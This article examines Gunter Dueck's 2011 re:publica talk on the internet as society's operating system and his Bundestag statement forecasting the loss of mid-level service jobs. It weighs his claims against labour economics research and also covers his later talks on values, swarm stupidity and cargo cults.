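# Gunter Dueck's re:publica talks on the internet as society's operating system

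## What was the 2011 talk, and how did it spread?

Gunter Dueck, born in Hildesheim in 1951, is a German mathematician, author and speaker who spent nearly 25 years at the computer company IBM. In April 2011 he gave a talk called "Das Internet als Gesellschaftsbetriebssystem" ("The internet as society's operating system") at re:publica, a yearly conference on digital life, in Berlin. The title describes the internet as the layer on which a society's services, work and institutions run. In December 2011 he put related views in writing for the Bundestag, the German parliament. In that text, Dueck (2011) forecast that software and networks would do to services what robots had done to factory work, and would eliminate "very, very many" jobs.

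### The speaker and his audience

Dueck was a professor of mathematics before he joined IBM, where his last post was chief technology officer, according to the short biography in re:publica's *#rp19-Speaker Gunter Dueck on shrinking attention spans* (2019). The biography accompanying a later talk, *The World after Cloud Computing & Big Data*, gives the post more precisely as chief technology officer of IBM Germany, the company's national subsidiary. He also held the rank of Distinguished Engineer, and he left IBM in 2011, the year of the talk.

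Dueck described his job more modestly than his title suggests. In the IBM podcast *Dynamic infrastructure solutions for an intelligent world*, he called himself the German business leader for "dynamic infrastructure", IBM's label for flexible, shared computing capacity. He ran a small, hand-picked group that was reorganising this fairly new line of business. He therefore knew the shift of work onto networks from the supplier's side, which is a good reason to take him seriously on what the technology could do, but a weaker reason to do so on how quickly banks and ministries would adopt it. His job also gave him a professional interest in the change he was predicting.

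He was known inside the company for his independence. Colleagues nicknamed him "Wild Duck", a play on his surname mentioned in CODE_n's *Gunter Dueck*, an interview he gave after leaving. Since 2011 he has lived mainly from books and lectures, with some work as a business angel, a private investor who backs and advises young companies. His books cover the future of work, management, education and innovation.

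The conference where Dueck spoke, re:publica, had grown out of German blogging. Tanja and Johnny Haeusler of the blog Spreeblick, Markus Beckedahl of netzpolitik.org and Andreas Gebhard of the firm newthinking communications opened the first one in April 2007. They had hoped for 300 guests and got 700, according to the re:publica history of 2013, or 800, according to an earlier page by the organisers, *The conference*. By 2010 attendance had reached 2,700. *The conference* lists journalists and developers in the audience, but also managers, teachers, students, scientists and artists, many of them there for both work and pleasure.

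The fifth conference ran from 13 to 15 April 2011 in three neighbouring Berlin venues, the Kalkscheune, the Friedrichstadtpalast and the Quatsch Comedy Club. It drew 3,000 participants, according to re:publica's own review five years later, *The Big #rpReview*. The conference had no motto, and much of the programme dealt with the Arab Spring. Beckedahl presented a new lobby group for internet users, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman spoke on the hacker collective Anonymous, and Noha Atef described how Egyptians had used social media during the revolution. The Federal Agency for Civic Education, bpb (2011), ran a live blog and asked whether the internet was improving democracy or whether data-hungry companies would soon take it over.

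Most of this was about politics, media and rights. Dueck, who came from a large corporation, spoke about society as a whole. The organisers placed his talk in "re:learn", a track that became a fixed part of the programme that year.

### What the record shows of the talk

The written record of the talk itself is short. The blogger Daniel Fiene gives the exact title in a post of 15 April, and the organisers' retrospective calls it an "entertaining speech" on the internet as the operating system of our society. Neither records the order of Dueck's points, his examples or how long he spoke. The talk took place during the three-day conference, but the exact day is uncertain.

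Dueck's December statement is eleven pages long and full of examples. Some of them may well have come from the talk, but the statement alone does not show which ones. He wrote it for a different audience, in reply to a questionnaire that ranged from start-up finance to working hours, and he does not mention the talk in it.

A mocking word linked with Dueck, *Flachbildschirmrückseitenberatung* (roughly, "advice given from behind a flat screen"), may also come from the talk, but this is unconfirmed. It describes a customer looking at the back of a monitor while an employee reads out what is on the front. The word would suit a talk on the internet and service work, but it does not appear in the December statement, and neither Fiene nor the organisers connect it with the talk.

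The statement is a better guide to Dueck's manner. The commission asked why so many attempts to start companies fail despite all the advice available. Dueck replied that Wall Street investors had told him one attempt in ten succeeds, even when the investors help manage the company. He then asked the politicians what percentage of laws have exactly the effect their makers hoped for, and whether that figure is any better than Wall Street's. Since he wrote this way to a parliament, he was probably at least as blunt in front of 3,000 bloggers and their friends.

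### The operating-system metaphor

An operating system is the software between a computer's hardware and its programs. It divides processor time and memory among running programs, organizes files, controls who may open them, and manages the screen, keyboard and network. The developers of a word processor do not have to write code for every make of printer, because their program can pass print requests to the operating system. This makes programs much easier to write. But a program can do only what the operating system allows, so whoever controls the operating system has power over everything that runs on it.

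In a society, the "programs" are its institutions. A bank, a school and a public office each maintain their own ways of identifying people, storing records, passing on documents and dealing with the public at a counter. If the internet supplies these functions to all of them, each can stop maintaining its own version and keep only what is specific to it.

Banks had already gone some way in this direction. In the December statement, Dueck points out that various banks have specialised transaction banks process their transactions jointly, while customers still see separate banks. He wanted public offices to separate the processing of cases from the rest of their work in the same way. The parallel with schools is looser. The common layer could explain standard material, as the Khan Academy's video lessons, whose "magic" Dueck praises in the statement, already did for anyone with an internet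 connection. The teacher's remaining role is a larger question, and part of his programme for changing institutions.

Dueck never calls the internet society's operating system in the statement, but he does use the term for smaller things, including a "Home Operating System". This would be open-source software, whose code anyone may use and extend, that lets people control everything in their house from a computer or phone. In his example, a neighbour brings a crate of apples while the owner is abroad, and the owner sees the neighbour through the door camera and unlocks the door from a smartphone so the apples can go into the cellar. Dueck adds that such a system would also save a good deal of energy if used well to control the heating.

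Dueck thought that no industry wanted to build the system, even though the technology was not an obstacle. Energy companies would lose revenue, and links between industries could upset existing positions of power. He saw the same difficulty with cars, asking who would be in charge if a smartphone could control all the functions of a car's operating system, "Daimler or Apple?" He argued more generally that many useful systems belong above the separate industries, which is why hardly anyone builds them. He proposed open-source development as the way around this.

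This is the closest the statement comes to the title of the talk, and it makes the metaphor more precise. An operating system for a society would have to be shared by industries that compete with one another or have never had to cooperate. In the interview with CODE_n, given after Steve Jobs's death in October 2011, Dueck returned to the broader metaphor. He said the internet would become the world's "operating system", and growth in new fields such as medical, genetic and solar technology would follow, building on that common layer.

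Another passage of the interview helps explain why a technologist would care so much about the layer. Dueck said that Leonardo da Vinci already had the idea of a flying machine, but modern air travel also needed airports, controllers to keep the planes apart and belts to return the luggage, all cheap enough for a 49-euro ticket. He estimated that everything beyond the idea was 99.9 percent of the work. On that view, the internet of 2011 was more valuable as infrastructure than as an invention.

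The metaphor has a weak point, though. A single organisation usually decides what goes into an operating system and can send every user the same update, but nobody can do that to a savings bank and a registry office. Institutions, unlike programs, can also resist a change, and their staff, budgets and legal duties give them reasons to. Dueck knew this, and writes in the statement that any large redesign of public administration runs into the limits of each authority's jurisdiction and Germany's federal structure. Still, a listener who took "operating system" literally would expect the change to happen faster than Dueck's account of the obstacles would justify.

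### O'Reilly's version

The image of the internet as an operating system predates the 2011 talk. In 2010 Tim O'Reilly, the American publisher of computer books who had helped popularise the term "Web 2.0", wrote a long essay called "The State of the Internet Operating System". Weiß (2010) summarised it for German readers in *Das Internet-Betriebssystem*, on the blog neunetz.com, and listed the subsystems that O'Reilly thought such a system had: search, media access, communications, identity and the social graph (the record of who knows whom), payment, advertising, location, activity streams, time, image and speech recognition, and government data.

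O'Reilly meant the comparison almost literally. Someone who writes a restaurant guide for phones does not need to draw maps or set up a payment system, because the program can get the user's position from one online service and leave the billing to another. O'Reilly was describing ordinary software and writing for developers, whom he urged to build platforms for a connected future. Dueck applied the comparison to banks and public offices that rely on online services. His version is less precise, because it has no equivalent of O'Reilly's list of eleven subsystems, each of which a developer could check for. That makes it harder to say when a society has acquired its operating system.

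In the passage that Weiß quotes, O'Reilly raises the same question about the web as a whole that Dueck asks about Daimler and Apple. O'Reilly says Apple and Microsoft were aiming at vertically integrated systems, while Google favoured open-source software at the front end but kept control of the services behind it. Each company wanted users to enter through a point that led to its own services.

### Reception and the Bundestag hearing

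The video was online within a day of the conference's end. In his post of 15 April, Fiene (2011) regretted missing Dueck's talk and reported that many people were raving about it ("Viele schwärmten"). He embedded the recording, which he had found through another blog, Der Web-Architekt, and promised to watch it. This second-hand praise is good evidence of the mood at the conference, though it gives little indication of whether Dueck had convinced anyone.

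Little else is recorded about the talk's reception in 2011 and 2012. The record contains no dated view counts or detailed criticism from those years, so the size of the online audience is unknown, and the lack of recorded objections doesn't show that everyone agreed. Dueck had noticed the appeal of video himself. He told CODE_n that people were reading fewer books and that "digital natives prefer a snappy speech on YouTube".

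The re:publica organisers picked out Dueck's speech when they looked back on the 2011 conference in 2016. He spoke there again that year, and re:publica's *Much Ado about Grey Geese* describes his lecture, which compared project kick-offs to geese that make a noise whether or not there is a fox. He returned in 2019. By then the newspaper *Die Zeit* had called him the "court jester of the digital elite", a label that the careers magazine karriereführer repeated when he was 62. It can be read as a compliment, since a jester may tell the court what others may not, but it also presents him as an entertainer.

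The Bundestag's inquiry commission on the internet and digital society approached Dueck as an expert for a public hearing on 12 December 2011 about changes in the digital economy and the digital world of work. It sent out eighteen questions in advance, ten about companies, innovation and sustainability and eight about work. In his answers to the questions about work, Dueck explained why he expected so many service jobs to disappear. He did not connect the invitation with his talk eight months earlier, and his position at IBM would have been reason enough to ask him.

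## Why did Dueck expect mid-level service jobs to disappear?

In the Bundestag statement, Dueck analyzes jobs by task rather than listing occupations that will vanish. He considers which parts of an occupation could pass to software or the customer, and what happens to the parts that remain.

### How service work comes apart

Dueck calls the wider process the industrialisation of services. Companies keep simplifying digital work until software can do it, with or without a person's help, and they reorganise and cut staff as factories did. He saw this as the main trend in "old" industries such as finance and telecommunications, and thought public administration still had a great deal of room for it.

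Customers take over the simple part of the work. They look up a minor symptom or an easy legal point on Google, book their own trips and do their own banking. Dueck stresses that respected professions lose business this way too. According to the minutes of the Bundestag hearing, *Kurzprotokoll der 14. Sitzung* (2011), he described people searching for diagnoses instead of seeing a doctor but added that he did not approve of it.

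Some simple work still needs a person on the spot, but if software supplies most of the knowledge, almost anyone can do it and the pay falls. Dueck's example of such a semi-automated job is taxi driving, where the satnav now holds more information than the driver. A newcomer with a satnav can offer passengers nearly the same service as a driver who spent years learning the city's streets. Elsewhere in the statement, Dueck expects cars to drive themselves and come when called by smartphone, so even the badly paid driving jobs may eventually disappear.

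That leaves the difficult work, which Dueck calls professional service. There is less of it than there was of the old mix of easy and difficult work, and it is harder on average because the easy cases have gone. Clients go to a lawyer, a doctor or a travel agent only when they cannot manage alone, and then they want a real expert. Dueck thinks much of what such an expert needs is skill in negotiating, selling, teaching, coordinating and coping with criticism, rather than specialist knowledge. At the hearing, he said he liked to joke that people could find hard skills on Google.

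Mid-level jobs are worst affected under this account because so many of them combine routine and difficult work. An employee may earn a middling salary for handling routine questions most of the day and hard ones the rest. Once the two are separated, the routine part pays badly or not at all, and the hard part goes to whoever is best at it. Digital work also makes each person's output visible, and Dueck thought employers were coming to pay for results instead of hours, as if their staff were subcontractors. This makes the work easier to divide, since an employer who can measure each task can also price it separately.

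When the commission asked Dueck about "Prekarisierung", the spread of insecure work, he called it a symptom. In his view, the cause was that work was splitting into a part that computers can handle, with unskilled people doing the physical tasks, and a part that calls for a fully developed personality.

### Ten advisers

Dueck gives no numbers, but his argument depends on them, as an invented example shows. Ten advisers spend 60 percent of their time on simple enquiries and 40 percent on difficult ones. If customers start to handle the simple enquiries themselves, the remaining work fills the time of only four advisers, and six jobs go. If demand for difficult advice then rises by half, there is work for six advisers. To keep all ten, that demand would have to reach 2.5 times its original level.

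More generally, if a share *s* of the work disappears, demand for the rest must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep everyone employed. When simple tasks take up a fifth of the day, the factor is 1.25, which a growing business might reach within a few years. When they take up nine-tenths, it is 10. Dueck's argument is therefore strong for occupations that consist mostly of simple tasks and weak for those with only a few. He does not estimate the share for any occupation, which is probably the largest gap in his argument.

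The example also assumes that the two kinds of work can be fully separated, which may not be true. A patient who arrives with a wrong diagnosis from the web can take more of the doctor's time than one who arrives without a diagnosis. If demand for difficult advice rises by half and each difficult case also takes a third longer, there is work for eight advisers rather than six.

In other ways the example is too optimistic. The remaining adviser jobs might go to people outside the original ten, because someone good at explaining forms may be poor at negotiating. The firm might also keep the simple enquiries and give them to low-paid staff with good software. Ten people would then still have work, but only four of them would have anything like the old job. So mid-level jobs can disappear even if the number of people employed doesn't fall.

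### Cash machines and cloth

Automation can also make a service so much cheaper that people buy more of it, and the extra demand can save the jobs. Bank tellers are the usual example. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines took over much of the tellers' most common work, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them. The number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, and the number of teller jobs did not fall.

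The formula from the ten advisers applies here. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, the number of branches had to rise by 54 percent to keep every urban teller in work. It rose by 43 percent, which on these averages implies about 7 percent fewer tellers in urban branches. Bessen's count of all teller jobs still shows no decline, so his objection holds, but the extra demand only roughly offset the jobs lost to machines.

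In his other example, power looms removed 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. For that to happen, output must have risen about fifty-fold or more. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2016), complete automation of a job must reduce employment, while partial automation may increase it, even if machines do most of the work. The effect of partial automation depends on how strongly demand responds when the price falls.

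Dueck does not discuss tellers or weavers, but his account suggests why mid-level service jobs could fare differently. Looms made cloth cheaper, and people bought more of it. Answering a simple legal question on Google does not make lawyers cheaper for hard ones. If anything, hard cases will cost more because they need better lawyers. Nothing in this process would raise demand for difficult advice 2.5-fold. The cash machine was also an unusually favourable case, because it made branches cheaper to run while customers kept visiting them. A bank has little reason to open another branch if its customers do everything from home.

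This reply is sound but incomplete. Demand for difficult services can still grow for reasons unrelated to software. An ageing population, for example, needs more doctors even if people look up medical information online. Customers will also spend the money they save on something else, which creates work in other occupations. Dueck accepts this last point. He writes of a shift of jobs and expects the new ones to usually be better, because a task that software could already do would not have become a new job.

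Dueck and Bessen disagree less than it first appears. Bessen describes how handling cash became less important for tellers, while dealing with small businesses and selling them financial products became more important. Dueck predicted much the same change for service work in general. Bessen concludes that technology had mostly moved workers into different jobs, not replaced them altogether. The German labour economist Klaus Zimmermann (2015) took a similar view in *Die digitale Arbeitswelt*. He expected different work, not less of it, and pointed out that forecasts of an "end of work" made 20 years earlier had not come true. But he also thought routine jobs were in danger and that the new ones would demand creativity, social intelligence and entrepreneurial thinking. The main disagreement is about whether enough new jobs appear, and how soon.

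### Routine tasks and job polarisation

Labour economists knew much of this before 2011. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, and help people who solve problems or deal with others. In 2007 Maarten Goos and Alan Manning described the resulting job polarisation in Britain. Routine jobs are concentrated in the middle of the pay scale, so employment there shrinks relative to high-paid and low-paid work. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) summarises research showing that the most skilled jobs and low-paid service jobs both gained a larger share of employment, and that real hourly wages in those service jobs also rose.

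Dueck was therefore not the first to forecast a decline in mid-level jobs, but he adds to the economists' version. He argues that a company does not need to automate a task fully if the internet lets customers do it unpaid. He also extends the argument to doctors and lawyers, whose work looks far from routine. The polarisation research holds that badly paid service jobs grow in number because computers cannot do them, while Dueck argues that jobs become badly paid because computers can do the part that used to require knowledge.

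Later research supports him on that point. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) found that when automation removed an occupation's less expert tasks, wages rose and employment fell. The opposite happened when it removed the expert tasks. The study covered more than 300 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, according to MIT Sloan.

Autor and Thompson (2026) report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that, with computerisation, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent and their number fell by 32 percent, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent and their number grew by 175 percent. The accounting clerks resemble Dueck's shrinking group of experts, and the inventory clerks resemble his taxi driver.

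Neil Thompson, one of the two economists, also uses taxi drivers as an example. He told MIT Sloan that GPS had automated drivers' knowledge of the streets, which lowered wages but greatly increased the number of drivers. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), the number of American taxi drivers more than doubled between 2000 and 2018, while their wages fell by 5 percent relative to those of other workers. Uber and similar services also contributed to these changes. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) points out that they in effect deregulated the trade by letting people drive passengers in their own cars without a taxi medallion or a chauffeur's licence.

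The growth in the number of drivers fits poorly with Dueck's prediction. He was right that software would push down the pay of such jobs, but the same change let more people do them. Splitting service work would eliminate "very, very many" jobs only if customers or machines also took over more work than the low-paid jobs added.

### The farming analogy

Dueck expected administrative jobs to shrink much as farm jobs had. In the Bundestag statement, he writes that 44 percent of workers were employed on the land when he was a child, and that the commission could have asked then what tractors, combine harvesters and beet lifters would do to them. By 2011 the share was just under 2 percent, and Germany had always found new fields of work for the rest. At the hearing he gave the figures as about 50 percent after the Second World War and 1.7 percent in 2011.

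The figure for 2011 is sound. LSKN's *Erwerbstätige in Niedersachsen und im Bundesgebiet nach Wirtschaftsbereichen 2011* (2012), from the statistical office of Lower Saxony, puts 650,000 of Germany's 41.1 million workers, or 1.6 percent, in farming, forestry and fishing.

The 44 percent figure for his childhood is wrong. Official West German statistics in *Wirtschaftliche und soziale Gliederung der Bevölkerung* put the share of workers in farming, forestry and fishing at 24.6 percent in 1950 (the year before his birth), 18.4 percent in 1955 and 10.9 percent in 1965 (the year he turned 14). One has to go back to the German Empire to find a share near 44 percent. *Entwicklung der Struktur der Erwerbsbevölkerung* gives 43.5 percent for 1882. The "about 50 percent" he mentioned at the hearing is even further off.

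The mistake matters because Dueck uses farming to show how large a change a society can absorb. A fall from 44 percent to 2 percent within his lifetime would be an astonishing precedent. In fact that fall took nearly 130 years. The change he did live through, from about a quarter of all workers to less than a fiftieth, is still enormous, and West Germany coped with the early part of it remarkably well:

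| West Germany, millions of people | 1950 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 5.02 | 2.97 |
| Industry and construction | 8.69 | 13.22 |
| Trade and transport | 2.92 | 4.78 |
| Other services | 3.75 | 6.19 |
| All in work | 20.38 | 27.15 |
| Registered unemployed | 1.58 | 0.15 |

The figures up to 1956 exclude Berlin, so they somewhat overstate the growth. Even so, farming lost two million workers in 15 years while unemployment almost vanished.

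It is doubtful that office workers could expect the same. More than half of the people working on the land in 1950 were relatives helping on a family farm, and only a million were employees. For a farmer's son or daughter, a factory job often meant a first regular wage. A clerk who loses a salaried job in mid-career gives up more, and by Dueck's own account faces a choice between much harder work and much worse pay. People also left the land during the "economic miracle", when industry was hiring. Dueck concedes part of this, writing that with motorways to build and cars to make, nobody really had to search for the new work.

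Farming does support his argument in another respect. Machines made food cheaper to produce, but people can eat only so much more of it, so demand could not grow enough to preserve farm jobs the way it had preserved weaving jobs. Dueck's forecast is reasonable if demand for simple advice and form-filling is limited like demand for food, but not if it can grow as demand for cloth did.

### Why he would not wait for the market

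Dueck thought new jobs would come, but too slowly if politicians left them to the market, because the market would automate existing jobs first. New industries depend on things no single company can provide, such as better networks for telemedicine and for machines that communicate with each other, or enough people with the right training. He wrote that a company that wanted to open a large battery research centre in Germany would probably not find the engineers.

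Economic history partly supports Dueck. Bessen, who is much more optimistic than Dueck about the number of jobs, writes that factory wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution, until technical skills and training became standardised. Bessen thought something similar was happening with computers, because schools could not keep up and employers had little reason to teach skills that might soon be obsolete or to train employees who might leave.

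New kinds of work do seem to build up gradually. Between 2011 and 2023, 18 percent of American workers held jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. That share is modest after more than 40 years, but it understates how many people can find a new job, because existing occupations also grow. New work also tends to pay better, as Dueck expected. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, attribute its appearance to surges in demand at particular places and times. A government can cause such a surge by building networks or motorways, but so can a private boom, and the West German recovery that Dueck cites drew on plenty of private demand. His precedent therefore shows that new work can arrive in time, but not that the state has to bring it about.

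## How did Dueck think institutions would have to change?

When the Bundestag commission asked what balance of jobs it should expect from digital networks, Dueck called the question annoying. He replied in the Bundestag statement that politicians should decide what they wanted and ask, "What should we bring into being?" His own answers covered schools, networks, old industries and public offices, and most of them follow from his view that service work was splitting into routine and difficult parts.

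### Schools and universities

Dueck wanted schools and universities to develop people who can lead projects, sell and negotiate. German education, he wrote, taught right up to the final degree only subject expertise and standard knowledge for uniform exams, which is the easiest kind of knowledge to digitise. A program can look up any answer that examiners can mark against a fixed key, so graduates with little else to offer compete with software from their first day at work.

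Dueck also wrote that university researchers put little effort into teaching because it earns them no credit, and that they rarely help turn their findings into products for the same reason. He had watched this for years at IBM's scientific centre. He didn't propose a different incentive, and he thought Germans understood innovation too poorly for deeper measures to be worth discussing yet.

It is also doubtful whether schools can teach such personal skills. Dueck himself wrote that most start-ups fail because of the founder's personality, and he wanted experienced investors to develop that personality or, if necessary, tell founders they were unsuited to the work. If some adults are beyond training, a school that graded negotiation might mostly reward children who were already confident. His best reply is in another answer, where he calls putting an idea into practice an art that people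 learn by doing, often too late to save their first project. Schools could at least let pupils run their first project early, when failure does less harm. He did not say what such lessons would look like.

Cost is the other difficulty. In his 2013 re:publica talk, *Aufruf zum metakulturellen Diskurs* (archived on TIB AV-Portal, a German science library's video archive), Dueck said television interviewers kept asking him who would pay for teachers who act as mentors. Cutting classes from 40 pupils to 15 takes 2.7 times as many teachers, and putting two in each room, as he said Sweden did, takes 5.3 times as many. (He rounded these to three and six.) Dueck advised telling people who care about money that more teachers would pay off financially, but he didn't estimate the return.

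He also objected to comparing German and Swedish pupils by tests of memorised knowledge, because the tests ignored the personal development that Swedish schools aimed for. The complaint is reasonable, but it creates a problem for his own reform. Skills that are hard to test may be safe from software, but a ministry would struggle to tell whether its expensive new schools were teaching them.

### Networks, services and old industries

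Dueck wanted much faster networks, mainly for the new industries they would make possible. He thought they could also change where people live. With very fast DSL and a small airport nearby, people could do skilled work from a village and travel when they had to, so growth would not need to concentrate in big cities.

Dueck also wanted basic knowledge and software to be free to everyone. The state could hire a radio orchestra for a few years to record all of classical music, and hospitals could put pictures or films of their patients online, such as 500 cases of chickenpox for inexperienced doctors to study. He expected this to stimulate business, as free motorways had helped tourism. Industries would also change faster and more uniformly if everyone had the same tools.

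Dueck proposed a "services policy" as a successor to the industrial policy of earlier decades. It would make Germany a country of high-quality professional services by starting an upward spiral of new jobs and better-trained people. The state would have to work on both together, since companies do not open where they cannot find staff and people do not train for jobs that do not exist. Dueck named no subsidies, laws or budget, so his proposal is closer to a goal than a policy.

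Dueck was more definite about what the state should stop doing. Banks, insurers, publishers, telephone companies and makers of printing presses were losing ground to digital versions of what they sold, and he didn't want the state to keep "prolonging deaths", as he thought it had done with farming and mining. He thought governments protected the wrong side because declining industries still had political power and new ones did not, and that this was why Germany had produced no Amazon or Google.

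Dueck applied this to the car industry. He estimated that at most a tenth of all cars are on the road at once, so a tenth as many would be enough if every car were a self-driving taxi. The true number would be higher, because taxis also drive empty between passengers. He accepted that the change might eliminate millions of jobs and compared it to peace in Europe, which means barracks close.

This advice only works if a government recognises a dying industry in time, and Dueck's own examples show how hard that is. He counted makers of printing presses among the threatened industries, while many makers of specialised machinery were flourishing on exports to Asia. Both are old branches of mechanical engineering, so a ministry could not have told them apart by age or type of product.

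### Public offices

Dueck thought public offices could integrate, simplify and automate much of their work if they first separated case processing from everything else. With parking permits, for example, the town would still set the rules, advise residents and decide disputed cases, while a centre shared by hundreds of towns checked the address, took the payment and issued the permit. A shared centre can afford good software that is too expensive for a small town.

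Federal structures are an obstacle because towns and states would have to agree on common forms and data, and on who is responsible for mistakes. Dueck's model was banks that share transaction centres. This avoids part of the problem because each town could keep making its own decisions, just as each bank keeps its own customers. But banks join such centres to save money. An office that would lose staff and budget has less reason to join, and Dueck did not say who should make it do so.

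### Pay by results

Dueck thought employment would also have to change. Employers would begin to measure each person's output and pay for results, and large differences between colleagues would become visible. He compared the new employee to an insurance agent, who earns only on the policies he sells, and doubted that many people were psychologically ready to work like that.

Dueck described staff and managers as constantly fighting over promotion and relegation, like clubs in the football league, and blamed this for "the whole burnout problem". People would have to learn to live calmly with a performance level that everyone could see. Managers deliberately prevented this, he wrote, by comparing people aggressively so that they always felt guilty. Employees who felt overwhelmed then worked *Angstüberstunden*, unpaid overtime done out of anxiety. The law limited the working day to ten hours,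 but he thought most people ignored this limit. Those who did not feel the pressure enjoyed their new freedom.

Dueck thought employees had to defend their private lives themselves, together or through a union, because he did not expect employers to solve the problem. A company can burn out its low-paid staff and hire cheaper replacements, he wrote, even though employers like to present work-life balance as in their own interest.

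Burnout surely has other causes, since nurses and teachers suffer from it even though their output is hard to measure. Counting results also fits poorly with the rest of his forecast, because it works best for simple, separate tasks, which he expected software and customers to take over. The work he expected to remain, such as negotiating and leading, usually depends on several people. An adviser who takes the hardest cases will also close fewer cases, so paying by the case would penalise the experts he wanted Germany to have.

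### The 2013 talk: toothpaste and values

Dueck next spoke at re:publica in 2013 and called it his second appearance there, so he did not speak in 2012. He also gave talks there in 2015, 2016 and 2019, and may have given others.

He opened his 2013 talk by recalling that in 2011 he had used the word *Flachbildschirmrückseitenberatung* to mock bank advisers, whose work he thought an unskilled assistant could now do. The audience had been dismayed and disbelieving, he said, and his phone had vibrated for hours afterwards, until he found that he had about a thousand followers on Twitter. He complained that nothing had changed in the two years since.

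Dueck said people quarrel over details because they disagree about what human beings are like and never discuss it. He distinguished five outlooks, using colours borrowed from a book about stages of culture. Red stands for obedience to a boss, blue for duty and order, orange for results and competition, green for community, and yellow for independent individuals who look after themselves. Someone with a blue outlook thinks a pupil with bad marks has neglected a duty and must repeat the year. The Swedes, he said, would never make a child repeat a year, because they want to develop every child. Whether a basic income seems absurd or obvious depends on whether one believes that people with enough to eat would stop working or begin to do something worthwhile.

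Dueck gave the example of a couple who have argued for 30 years about whether to squeeze or roll up the toothpaste tube. They could notice that they keep repeating the same quarrel, then talk about the values behind it. He said Germany needed that kind of debate because the move to a knowledge society required a new idea of what people should be like. In his view, talk shows only set the old positions against each other.

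This also helps explain why his school reform was stuck. He said that many teachers want to develop their pupils' personalities but the curriculum leaves no time for it, especially where secondary school has been shortened by a year. In a culture of duty, every mistake must be somebody's fault, so officials protect themselves by forbidding things. He mentioned Bavaria's resistance to teachers using Facebook in school.

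Dueck also criticised his listeners. He said they came to re:publica each year to hear people they agreed with, but were a small minority outside the hall. They would have to win over open-minded people first, with arguments that mattered to those people, and then the sceptics. He returned to the theme in *Gegen Mesakommunikation und Ethnozentrismus* (Dueck, 2014), a four-page article in a computer science journal.

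Dueck's diagnosis fits disputes where each side misunderstands the other, but many of the obstacles he listed in 2011 are conflicts of interest. A finance minister can understand why a teacher wants classes of 15 but not have the money for them, and a state government can see the point of a shared processing centre and still want to keep its own.

### Swarm stupidity

In his 2015 talk, "Schwarmdummheit!", Dueck turned from public debate to meetings. According to the TIB AV-Portal abstract, he asked why people who seemed really good when they were hired or elected waste so much time once they sit down together. His book *Schwarmdumm* (Dueck, 2015) has the full argument. It uses "swarm stupidity" to describe how simplistic solutions beat excellent ones when people meet under pressure of work.

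The process starts when managers raise targets until nobody has time to spare, so a single late task delays everyone who depends on it. The team then holds meetings to revise the plan and find out who was to blame. This leaves even less time for the work, so more tasks run late.

A standard result from queueing theory supports this part of the argument, at least for tasks that arrive at random and vary in length. If a worker is busy for a share *u* of the time, a new task waits on average *u*/(1 − *u*) times as long as a typical task takes. The wait is four times as long at 80 percent and 19 times as long at 95 percent. A manager who fills the last idle hours of the week gains a little output but can make it very hard to finish work on time.

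Overloaded people also see only their own part of the organisation. Dueck liked to retell the story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. He wrote that some colleagues at IBM would call the company a computer manufacturer, others a software developer or a consultancy, and few could describe the whole.

Dueck gives the comic example of a meeting to plan a Christmas party. Someone suggests honouring the year's best employees at the party, to save organising a second event. The group now needs criteria for "best", a fair share of women and a balance between departments. One head of department refuses to nominate any of his people because he would miss his targets without them, and a top performer asks not to be chosen for fear of missing his own targets. Finally, all 20 people vote for a larger meeting with subcommittees. The scene is invented but convincing, because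 each step is a sensible response to the one before.

Dueck was attacking the fashion for "swarm intelligence", whose supporters held up ants as model teams. In a column in *Welterschütterung* (Dueck 2015), he cited a new study that had tracked individually marked ants. Only 2.6 percent worked without real breaks, nearly three-quarters were idle more than half the time, and the rest did nothing recognisable. He joked that the last group must be head office. But the study is weak evidence that colonies are stupid. The researchers suggested that idle ants might be a reserve for lean times, which Dueck said human teams lacked.

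The stronger objection is that groups often do better than individuals. If 100 people guess a quantity and their errors are unrelated, the error of the average is typically a tenth of one person's. If their errors are moderately correlated (0.25), it is still about half, and adding more people hardly helps. Groups therefore estimate well when members think separately, but much worse when they have all just heard the boss's opinion. In their lecture outline *Wisdom of the Crowd/Die Weisheit der Vielen*, Krohn and Vorwerk (2011) compared experts, discussing groups and large groups as separate cases. The German writer Sascha Lobo, quoted in the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Networking*, thought swarm intelligence was possible if individual performance and group behaviour were in balance.

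Dueck partly agreed, allowing in the book that a group might be intelligent if its members could all see the whole. He went further in an essay for *Reden wir über Komplexität*, a 2017 issue of Roland Berger's magazine, where he wrote that many views cannot be condensed into something brilliantly simple. One person or a start-up could manage it, but a large company might need a brilliant new boss who steps in now and then. In the same issue, Linda Hill of Harvard Business School gave the opposite advice, telling companies to rely on "collective genius" and give it room to develop.

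Dueck's stronger claim, against groups themselves, is hard to square with his own proposals. In 2011 he had recommended open-source software as the way to build systems that no single industry would build, and large open-source projects depend on many people improving the same code. These projects mostly do without crowded meetings, so his case against meetings is much better than his case against groups.

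Some readers complained that the book offered no solution. In the preface to the 2018 paperback, Dueck told them not to take part in the mechanisms he describes, and admitted that this was about as helpful as telling a habitual overeater to eat half. The advice is also weak by his own account of the causes, because an employee who skips a meeting still has the same targets.

### Cargo cults and short attention spans

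Meetings explain why organisations do things badly, but Dueck's 2016 talk was about organisations that copy a good example carefully and still get nothing. In his version of the story, people in Melanesia saw American soldiers climb a tower during the Second World War, apparently to pray, after which planes arrived full of food. The islanders built towers and prayed too. According to TIB AV-Portal's *Cargo-Kulte*, a cargo cult arises when people reproduce the outward conditions correctly but miss something essential, so what they hope for does not happen.

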